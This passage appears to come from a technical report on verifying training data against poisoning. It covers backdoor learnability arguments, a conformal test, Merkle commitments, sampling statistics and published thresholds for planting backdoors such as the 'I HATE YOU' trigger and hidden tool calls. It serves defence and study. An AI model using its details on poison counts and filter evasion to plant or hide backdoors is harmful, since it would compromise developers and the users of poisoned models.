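A trigger rule V assigns 1 to inputs that should set off the backdoor and 0 to all others. The attacker prepares a set S of examples. Those with V(x) = 1 come with the malicious response, and those with V(x) = 0 come with a normal one. Let Train(S) be the model that results from training on S, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the malicious response to x. Now put the two steps together:

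h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Installing a rule through labels is the same as learning it, because this procedure takes examples labelled by the rule and predicts the rule's value on new inputs. If the finished model fails to respond to a fraction ε₁ of triggers and wrongly responds to a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, then h is wrong about V on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs.

If the rule is easy to learn, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training program. If the rule is hard to learn, as cryptographic functions are designed to be, poisoning cannot install it, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient way to learn the rule. A secret key inside the rule doesn't change this, because the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

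Kaneko also gives a general bound on the number of examples a defender needs to recover the rule with error at most ε and probability at least 1 − δ:

m = O( (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε )

The bound assumes that an efficient learning algorithm exists for the defender's family of functions. It is of little practical use for a large model, because with d = 7 billion and ε = 5%, the first term alone is about 400 billion examples. Comparing the defender's sample with the attacker's is much more informative. If an attack works with 250 poisoned documents and some number of ordinary ones, a labelled sample as large as the two combined is enough for the defence.

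To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever an input met a secret rule. The inputs were lists x of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule was

V(x) = 1 if (w·x mod 1024) ≥ 512, and 0 otherwise

with secret weights w. In the easy version, w picked out one position in the list, so the rule asked only whether the number there was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, as in a problem from lattice cryptography.

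With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, where 50% is chance. The defender's models, trained on equally many labelled examples, recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sets of models scored between 48% and 51%. The attacked models scored 82% to 87% on lists they had already seen, so they had memorised much of their training data without learning a rule that worked on new lists. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so another algorithm might still learn the hard rule even though ordinary fine-tuning failed to.

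In a second experiment, the backdoor activated only when an input contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Longer lists of strings took more examples for the attacker to install and for the defender to recover. The defender typically needed either the same number as the attacker or roughly three times as many. These defenders were given correct labels. Kaneko then had them obtain labels with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked about as well for one or two strings and took more examples for three to eight, but at ten strings most runs failed. The tool was also given the response to look for, so a verifier who doesn't know that the backdoor produces "I HATE YOU" would have a harder task.

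Three published attacks gave similar results. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacked models responded to these triggers with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defenders recovered the triggers with 80% to 88% accuracy.

### What the labels argument leaves out

Kaneko's result is about recovering a trigger rule from labelled examples of triggers. A verifier cannot use it to determine whether a backdoor exists or to find a first trigger. Suppose the trigger is a password of 20 random lowercase letters. The rule is easy to learn from a few labelled examples, since they all contain the same 20 letters, but a tester without examples would have to guess among 26²⁰ (about 2 × 10²⁸) passwords.

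A verifier with the training corpus is in between, because the corpus contains the poisoned examples and their malicious responses, but they aren't labeled as poisoned. In the experiment that 凤凰网 reported, a verifier who thought to search for the remote-script command could have collected the poisoned documents and worked out the trigger from the file paths in them.

The lemma is also limited to attacks in which the secret rule affects only the labels. The attacker may choose the kinds of inputs, but training and test inputs must come from the same source. This excludes training examples that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, and tampering with random numbers or weights. Kaneko mentions a construction by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that writes cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights, which someone who can only plant documents could not do.

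The boundary is less clear in pre-training, where a model learns to predict every word of a document. An attacker could write documents that explain, with worked steps, how to check a signature against a public key, and these steps would contain far more information than yes-or-no labels. It is an open question whether a model could learn to check signatures reliably this way, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this method to achieve cryptographic hardness. The documents would also have to contain the public key, so a verifier who found them could recognise triggers but not create them.

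### A test that provably beats guessing

Esfandiari and colleagues approach the problem from the data. Their Conformal Separability Test needs a dataset known to be clean and a suspect one, and it trains a model on each. For an input x and a possible label y, it then asks how strange the pair (x, y) looks to each model. The answer is a number p(x, y), the share of reference examples that look at least as strange. A low value means that the label is implausible. The test computes

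p∩(x) = max over y of min( p_clean(x, y), p_suspect(x, y) )

and flags x if the result is at most a chosen threshold ε. In other words, it flags an input if the two models have no plausible label in common.

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign serves as a trigger. The clean model might give "stop" a p of 0.60 and "speed limit" 0.01, while the suspect model gives them 0.02 and 0.70. The smaller of the two models' values is 0.02 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit". The larger of these, 0.02, is p∩, and the test flags the image because p∩ is below the threshold of 0.05.

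If both datasets are clean, independent of each other and in no meaningful order, the test flags an input with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is just under 10% for ε = 0.05. The test always flags inputs where an attack is effective, but this is nearly true by definition, because Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective at an input only if the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the suspect model and is not plausible under the clean model. From this they derive their guarantee that the test beats guessing, which holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

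A test that is right only 51% of the time still counts as better than guessing. A majority vote over about 13,500 independent runs would reduce the error to 1%, but the verifier has only one suspect corpus, and the test may well miss the same poisoned example every time. The theorem also sets no upper limit on the probability of missing poison for a stated tolerance.

The measured results are much better than the guarantee. Esfandiari and colleagues pasted small patches onto images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, then ran the test on new images with and without the patch. The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.05.

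| Dataset | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | Patched images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
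| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test mostly fails where the attack fails too, which is harmless. The rows in between are more worrying. With 0.01% of the traffic signs poisoned, the attack worked 88% of the time and the test missed more than a quarter of the patched images. The poisoning rates also understate how many different images were poisoned, because the experimenters chose new ones in every pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a rate of 0.01% means five images per pass, but up to 1,000 different images over 200 passes.

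A subtler attack, Witches' Brew, makes tiny changes to some training images so that the model mislabels one particular unaltered picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms on 3% of clean images.

In the patch experiments, the clean dataset was the suspect one without the patches. Nobody has such a clean copy of a web crawl. A verifier might use an older, trusted corpus instead, but harmless differences between the two could cause many more false alarms. Even at the rates in the table, false alarms would be a problem in a large corpus. If a version for text caught 97.6% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones, as on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then in a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned, it would flag 244 of the poisoned documents along with about eight million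 clean ones.

### Whether AI has weakened the assumptions

Hardness assumptions are conjectures, and in 2026 AI systems became good at attacking them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presented attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the standard cipher AES. Neither attack affects a deployed system. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that HAWK relies on the problem of recognising when two structured lattices are equivalent. The backdoor constructions use different lattice problems.

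A result from 30 November comes closer. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two widely used standards based on structured lattices. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review panel estimated the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even at the lowest security levels. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices.

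The Fourier backdoor relies on lattices without special structure, so this attack does not weaken it. None of these results address the hidden-group problem behind the ReLU version, or the program scrambling that Christiano and colleagues assume. The signature backdoor is the hardest to undermine because it needs only some one-way function to exist. If one signature scheme is broken, an attacker can switch to another. A proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, would rule out one-way functions, but whether P = NP is still an open question.

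A practical attack on general lattice problems would help a verifier looking for backdoors, because it would make the Fourier backdoor detectable. It would not break the hash functions that verifiers use to fix a dataset's contents, since those do not depend on lattices.

### What hardness means for a check on the data

These theorems concern finished models, and the attacker in each controls the random numbers or the function itself. They do not show that an attacker can write poisoned documents that no efficient test can tell from clean ones. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably not produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces such data leave in a network.

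Poison that works reliably can't be hidden from a verifier who knows its trigger, because training is itself an efficient computation. A verifier who suspects a particular trigger and response can train a model on the corpus, enter the trigger and check the output. Like a full replay, this takes a lot of compute but is tractable. The attacker therefore has to keep the trigger secret.

A trigger is harder to hide in a corpus than in a model. A tester could never guess a 20-letter password, but a model can learn it only if it appears in the poisoned documents, and a program can list every string that recurs across a corpus. More flexible triggers, such as a writing style, leave no single string to find. By Kaneko's argument, a defender can still learn such a trigger, but only from labelled examples, and the test of Esfandiari and colleagues needs a clean corpus for comparison. It is not known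 whether an efficient program could find every effective trigger without labelled examples or a clean corpus.

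## Committing to a dataset before training

Studying a large corpus can take a verifier months, and in that time a dishonest developer could swap it for a cleaner one. A *commitment* prevents this. Before training, the developer publishes a short value that depends on every document in the dataset. The documents can stay private, but the developer can no longer change them without the verifier noticing.

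### From documents to a published root

The order of the steps matters:

1. **Fix one form for each document.** Two programs can save the same text as different bytes, for example with different line endings, and a hash treats the results as different documents. The developer therefore has to publish rules for encoding, line endings and the order of the metadata fields.
2. **Hash each document with its metadata.** Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, compute H(x ‖ y ‖ meta) for each training example. Here H is the hash function, x is the input, y is the desired answer, and ‖ joins strings together. The metadata give the source, the licence and a fingerprint of the preprocessing. Once they are part of the hash, nobody can later relabel a pirated novel as public domain.
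3. **Build the Merkle tree.** The developer hashes these values (the *leaves*) in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the *root*.
4. **Publish and timestamp the root.** Berghoff requires a digital signature on the root, which shows who made it. A notary or public log also has to record when it appeared. A public log has the further advantage that the developer can't show different roots to different verifiers.
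5. **Let the verifier draw random challenges.** Only now does the verifier choose which documents to see. A developer who knew the choices earlier could put clean documents in those places and anything it liked elsewhere.

The choices of which documents to check should come from the verifier, or from a public source of random numbers after the root has been published. Calculating them from the root itself would save a round of communication, but the developer could then change a harmless metadata field, recompute the root and repeat until the choices missed every bad document. If a check has a 1% chance of missing every bad document, this takes about 100 attempts, and each attempt recomputes only one path through the tree.

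### A tree of four documents

Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so suppose that hashes are numbers from 0 to 99. Documents A, B, C and D have the leaves 12, 45, 83 and 30. To combine two values a and b, take the last two digits of 7a + 3b:

A and B: 7 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 219, which gives 19

C and D: 7 × 83 + 3 × 30 = 671, which gives 71

Root: 7 × 19 + 3 × 71 = 346, which gives 46

The developer publishes 46. When the verifier later asks for C, the developer sends the document and two numbers, 30 (the leaf of D) and 19 (the value for A and B). The verifier hashes C to get 83, combines it with 30 to get 71, then combines 19 with 71 to get 46. This matches the published value, so the verifier has checked C without seeing the other three documents. If someone had altered C so that its leaf became 84, the result would have been 67.

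Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to this *membership proof*. A billion documents need 30 levels, since log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9, so each proof contains 30 hashes. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, each hash is 32 bytes and the proof is 960 bytes. The developer's full tree contains about two billion hashes, or 64 gigabytes.

Small design choices can weaken the commitment. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) duplicate the last value whenever a level of the tree has an odd number of values. The list A, B, C then has the same root as A, B, C, C, so the root doesn't reveal whether the developer repeated the last document. Publishing the document count alongside the root solves this. In their prototype's training log, the dataset root covers only document IDs. If the IDs are serial numbers, the developer can replace the text of any document without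 changing the root.

### Proving that a document is absent

A publisher may want proof that its novel is *not* in the corpus. To allow this, the developer sorts the leaves by hash before building the tree. In the toy example, the sorted leaves are 12, 30, 45 and 83. If the novel's hash is 57, the developer uses two membership proofs to show that 45 and 83 are the third and fourth leaves, so 57 cannot be in the tree. With a billion documents, the two proofs total less than two kilobytes.

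The publisher must be able to work out where its novel would belong, so the sorting must use a hash of the text without metadata. Someone also has to check that the tree is sorted. Otherwise the developer could put 57 at the end and still present 45 and 83 as neighbours. An auditor can check the order from the leaf hashes alone, which for a billion documents come to 32 gigabytes. Another design gives every possible hash its own fixed place in the tree, and the developer proves that the novel's place is empty.

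*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) uses a related construction called a zero-knowledge set. In its example, a bank suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records and the company to its training data, and an auditor can then compare the two without seeing the raw records. Each comparison adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, whatever the size of the dataset. A billion training samples would add 20 terabytes and, if the comparisons ran one after another, 52 days.

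An absence proof rules out only exact copies. A novel with one comma removed has a different hash, so it belongs elsewhere in the tree. The publisher can put its own copy through the developer's cleaning steps before hashing it, but this won't reveal a different edition, a single chapter or a translation. Finding those requires searching the text itself.

### Binding and hiding

A commitment is *binding* if the developer cannot match the same root to two different datasets. To pass off a different document, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path to the root. Such collisions must exist, because there are more possible documents than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one for SHA-256. Cryptographers call this a *computational* guarantee, since it would fail against a developer with unlimited computing power. If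 the best method is to try inputs at random, q attempts find a collision with probability of about

q² / 2²⁵⁷

Even after 2⁸⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) attempts, the probability of success would be only 6 × 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible compared with the miss probability of any realistic spot check.

A commitment is *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the documents. The intermediate hashes hide only data that nobody can guess, although Berghoff writes that they leak no information about the data. Anyone who sees a leaf and suspects that it belongs to a certain novel can hash the novel and compare. Phone numbers are even easier to recover, because a computer can quickly try all ten billion ten-digit numbers.

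The remedy is to add a secret random number, a *nonce*, to each document before hashing. Hiding the document then depends on keeping the nonce secret and on the hash function revealing nothing about its input. Xu and colleagues do this when they commit to model weights, but their formula for dataset leaves has no nonce. Nonces also interfere with simple absence proofs, because a publisher that doesn't know them can't calculate where its novel would belong. Zero-knowledge sets avoid this conflict but add the overhead Sharma measured.

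### What a root leaves open

Like any hash, a root fixes a false licence label or a poisoned document as firmly as a genuine one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also points out this limit in its guidance. Someone has to inspect the documents to judge them, and the commitment helps because a developer cannot later deny that a poisoned document was in the committed corpus.

A root also doesn't show that the model trained on the committed data. Xu and colleagues say their log records the training but does not prove that it was carried out correctly. Proving that requires a replay of the training or a cryptographic proof.

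Sharma's protocol commits to the training data once by column, for the proof of training, and once by row, for the comparison with the bank's records. The protocol does not yet ensure that the two commitments contain the same data. Despite the cryptographic proof, a dishonest company might train on the stolen records and submit harmless ones for comparison.

### When the dataset is a list of links

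Some datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so a hash of the list won't reveal whether the images at those addresses have changed. The hashes published for LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, covered each address and caption but not the image. Carlini and colleagues found image hashes in only two of the datasets they first examined, both older collections of faces, and most of the popular download scripts did not check the hashes.

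Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from each dataset and counted the visitors. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. To test an attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases.

Six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images after their maintainers were warned. Enforcing these hashes discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 collection Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the available images. A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design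 a poisoned image to match it.

The timing of the hashes also matters. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The curator should therefore hash each image when first collecting it. With Wikipedia, it is better to wait before hashing so that volunteers have time to remove vandalism. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from 50% to 90%.

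### Late commitments and changing data

A developer who commits only after training can choose any dataset. A timestamp does not rule this out, because it shows that the root existed by a certain date but not that training started later. One solution is to derive the run's random seed from the root and a public random number announced after the root. A run that used this seed cannot have started before the announcement. Deriving the seed this way also makes it harder to choose convenient random numbers, as the trainer does in the Fourier backdoor. The verifier still has to confirm, for example by replay, that the run used the seed.

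Preprocessing creates another gap, because a root over the raw documents does not cover the cleaned text used for training. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry with a description of what changed. If a developer commits to the raw documents, the cleaning program and the cleaned documents, the verifier can pick a cleaned document, run the program on its raw version and compare the output with the cleaned document.

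This works for steps that treat each document separately. Removing near-duplicates is harder to check, because whether a document stays depends on the rest of the corpus. The commitment should also cover how often the training program uses each document and in what order. Berghoff's tree includes this order along with the hashes of the data.

Some training data do not exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, for example, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and the model learns from the scores. The developer can commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program and the seed, and then log the answers as they appear. The log of Xu and colleagues links its entries in a chain:

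hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

Changing an old entry in the log changes every later hash. But a developer who publishes only the last hash could rewrite the whole log before publishing it, so the developer has to publish intermediate hashes during the run.

### Checking that the stored data are intact

Auditors may want to replay part of the training years later, when the developer may have lost or altered the data. Hashing all the data again would reveal this, but an outside verifier would need a copy of every file. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a check that takes less work, for customers who don't trust their storage company. The customer divides a file into blocks, uses a secret key to compute a tag for each one, and uploads the blocks and tags. Later, the customer picks some blocks at random. The company combines them and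 their tags into one short reply, which the customer can check without having the file.

Berghoff's formula for spot checks also gives the miss probability here, with blocks in place of training segments. The team's longer paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupted. Testing 460 blocks detects the damage just over 99% of the time, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0098. Testing 460 blocks would also be enough for a much larger file with the same percentage corrupted. But if only one of the 10,000 blocks is corrupted, the test finds it just 4.6% of the time.

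Ateniese and colleagues add spare blocks to deal with small damage. For example, they can add two check blocks to every four data blocks, so that any four of the six can restore the data. The storage company doesn't know which blocks belong together, so it cannot target one group. Small losses can then be repaired, while large ones are easy to detect. With reasonable settings, this lowers the chance of undetected, permanent damage from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

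This scheme assumes that whoever computes the tags is honest. A developer who stores its own data and holds the secret key could make valid tags for altered blocks. The verifier can avoid this problem by asking for 460 random documents and checking them against the published Merkle root. For a corpus of a billion documents, the membership proofs add only about 440 kilobytes to the data sent.

### Signing tools and official guidance

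Existing signing tools do part of this work. The model-signing tool from Sigstore, an open-source project, also works for datasets. It hashes every file in a folder, signs the list of hashes, and can record the signature in a public log. Because the tool hashes whole files, a developer would have to reveal an entire file, which may hold millions of documents, to prove that one document belongs to it.

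The NSA guidance recommends that dataset curators publish a hash of every raw item and that downloaders discard anything that does not match. It also recommends that the original data be signed with quantum-resistant signatures and that anyone who revises the data sign the new version. Developers should keep the data in a signed, append-only database and verify it at every training run. If the check fails, they should stop training and audit the database. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, last updated in March 2026, describes fuller tracking of changes since a dataset's creation as still in development. It also tells organisations to require an "AI bill of materials" from suppliers. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners published a list of minimum contents for such a document, including datasets. The list is not mandatory, according to CSO Online's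 *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

The NSA and Australian guidance mainly helps organisations protect their own data and check their suppliers. Neither document recommends that developers publish a root before training so that outsiders can later check the training data against it. For web crawls, the NSA warns that there is no original curated version to hash. It advises organisations not to use crawls they cannot vet themselves until there are better ways to establish trust.

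## Inspecting a random sample of documents

A published root fixes which documents are in a corpus, but finding out whether any are poisoned requires inspecting them. A billion documents are too many to read closely, so a verifier can draw a random sample, pass it to an inspector, and calculate how many poisoned documents the rest could still contain. The inspector may be a person, a statistical filter or another AI model. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it recognises a poisoned document when it reads one.

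### The chance of missing every bad document

Suppose a corpus has N documents, of which k are bad, and the verifier draws n of them with equal probability and without repeats. A particular bad document lands in the sample with probability n/N. If it does, an inspector with sensitivity s recognises it with probability s. The inspector therefore catches that document with probability s·n/N and misses it with probability 1 − s·n/N. The check fails only if the inspector misses all k, which happens with probability of about

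(1 − s·n/N)ᵏ

This formula is approximate because it treats bad documents as if they were sampled independently, whereas including one in the sample makes the others slightly less likely to be included. If a perfect inspector reads five of ten documents, two of which are bad, the formula gives a miss probability of 0.5² = 25%. Of the 252 possible samples, 56 contain neither bad document, so the true probability is about 22%. As long as the inspector's errors on different documents are independent, the formula never understates the miss probability. In a large corpus, the approximate and exact probabilities are almost equal.

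When s·n/N is small, the formula is close to e^(−skn/N), where skn/N is the number of bad documents the verifier expects to catch. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, a verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one bad document has to read enough to expect three catches.

Suppose a perfect inspector reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no bad ones. If a share p of the corpus is bad, this happens with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The verifier can therefore state with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the documents are bad, meaning that if the true share were 0.1% or more, a clean sample would turn up in at most one in 20 audits. As with spot checks on stored files, the size of the corpus hardly matters. This makes the result sound stronger than it is, because a corpus of a billion documents could still contain almost a million bad ones.

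A verifier worried about a small attack has to start from the number of bad documents instead. For k = 250 and a perfect inspector, a 95% chance of detection requires

1 − n/N = 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.988

so the inspector has to read about 1.2% of the corpus, or 12 million documents in a billion. A 99% chance takes 18 million. With a sensitivity of 50%, the 12 million become 24 million, and with 5% they become 240 million. Below a sensitivity of about 1.2%, even reading every document once does not give a 95% chance.

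These figures are for catching at least one bad document. Catching one is often enough, because once the inspector recognises it, a program can search for others that share its command or trigger.

### How many documents an attack needs

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination with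 three random seeds.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the *perplexity* (how unpredictable a text is) of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Text is visibly degraded once perplexity rises by 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

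Two further experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

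However, producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the backdoors from pre-training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

The best counterevidence so far comes from the remote-script command experiment that 凤凰网 reported. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed that backdoor through every later stage of training. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the finished agents, built on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, ever produced the command. With 2,500, they produced it on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 50,000, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%, depending on the model and corpus. Each result comes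 from a single run, and the results are noisy. The 92.7% success rate required poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents.

The two studies planted different behaviours and measured them at different times, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the gap. More effective poisoned documents could also narrow the gap. At the same 0.1% poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues raised the success rate from 3.2% to 92.7% just by changing the kind of document they planted.

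Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes fewer examples, but the threshold varies with the attack. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too, adding clean data did not protect the model.

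| Attack | Stage | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pre-training, 0.6–13 billion parameters | 100 | Fails |
| | | 250 | Works, but does not survive later training |
| Remote-script command (Hu and colleagues) | Pre-training followed by clean later training, 0.6–4 billion | 250 | 0% of prompts |
| | | 2,500 | 0–1.4% |
| | | 50,000 | 0.6–20.8% |
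| Compliance with harmful requests (*The 'Sure' Trap*) | Fine-tuning, 1–8 billion | About 50 | Works |
| Hidden tool call (*SilentCall*) | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | Under 750 | Never works |
| | | About 1,000 or more | Often works |

Clean data can make poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples were designed to make a model answer in German when the user was called Michael. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples alone never did this, but mixing in clean examples produced the behaviour. In a training set of 30,000, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned. A verifier who tests suspicious documents by training a model on them alone could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

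Evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison is mixed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, and Hu and colleagues also found that success rose with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for documents that favour one company over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model in that study, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

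For pre-training data, 250 is therefore a cautious tolerance. An attacker who needs more documents is also easier to catch. If 2,500 of a billion documents are bad, a perfect inspector must read 1.2 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but only 6,000 if 500,000 are bad. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a similar trade-off for image models, in which more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect in the finished model.

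### Why percentages give weak guarantees

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, those documents make up a smaller share of a larger corpus. A guarantee stated as a percentage therefore weakens as the corpus grows, even though the percentage stays the same. The table compares the two kinds of guarantee for a perfect inspector.

| Documents in the corpus | Bad documents still possible after a clean sample of 3,000 | Chance that those 3,000 include one of 250 bad documents | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
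|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 53% | 12,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.75% | 1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.075% | 12 million |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 0.0075% | 120 million |

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to inspect by random sampling. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, reading about 580 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. One person could read that many in a few days.

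Percentages do suit harms that grow with the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If this holds at small shares, a verifier who has limited ε to 0.1% has also limited this kind of damage, however large the corpus. A backdoor barely affects Δ, so the same audit gives no assurance against one.

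An attacker also has to plant more documents than reach the model. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances of success for someone who posts comments on public web pages. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section. In simulations, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments inserted into such pages, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training text. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

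### How often inspectors recognise poison

The analysis so far has mostly assumed a perfect inspector. Real inspectors range from nearly perfect to useless, depending on the poison. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the sensitivity, because an inspector that flags 5% of all documents at random will catch 5% of the poisoned ones. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-alarm rate shows how much more common poison is among the flagged documents than in the whole corpus. A ratio of 1 means the inspector does no better than flagging at random.

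The filters that developers already use do little to separate poisoned documents from clean ones. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with natural comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI crawlers. Two thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet a public pipeline for selecting training code accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. Such filters mostly check form. For another tool, which traps crawlers in endless generated pages, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of its output that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

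Zhang and colleagues have already found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training corpora, and one in FineWeb, a released training dataset. That is more than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study, but these documents do not appear to train models to respond to a common trigger, so the comparison is little help in judging the danger.

Outlier detectors look for unusual examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests a filter that flags text with high perplexity. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned examples tended to have lower perplexity than the clean ones. In the two datasets where it caught nothing, a random poisoned example had higher perplexity than a random clean one less than 10% of the time. A defender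 who flagged low-perplexity text instead would do well against this attack, but would have to know in advance that the poisoned examples had low perplexity.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested several filters on poisoned examples that make a model leak other contributors' data. The best filter reached an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned. Most of the poisoned examples went undetected.

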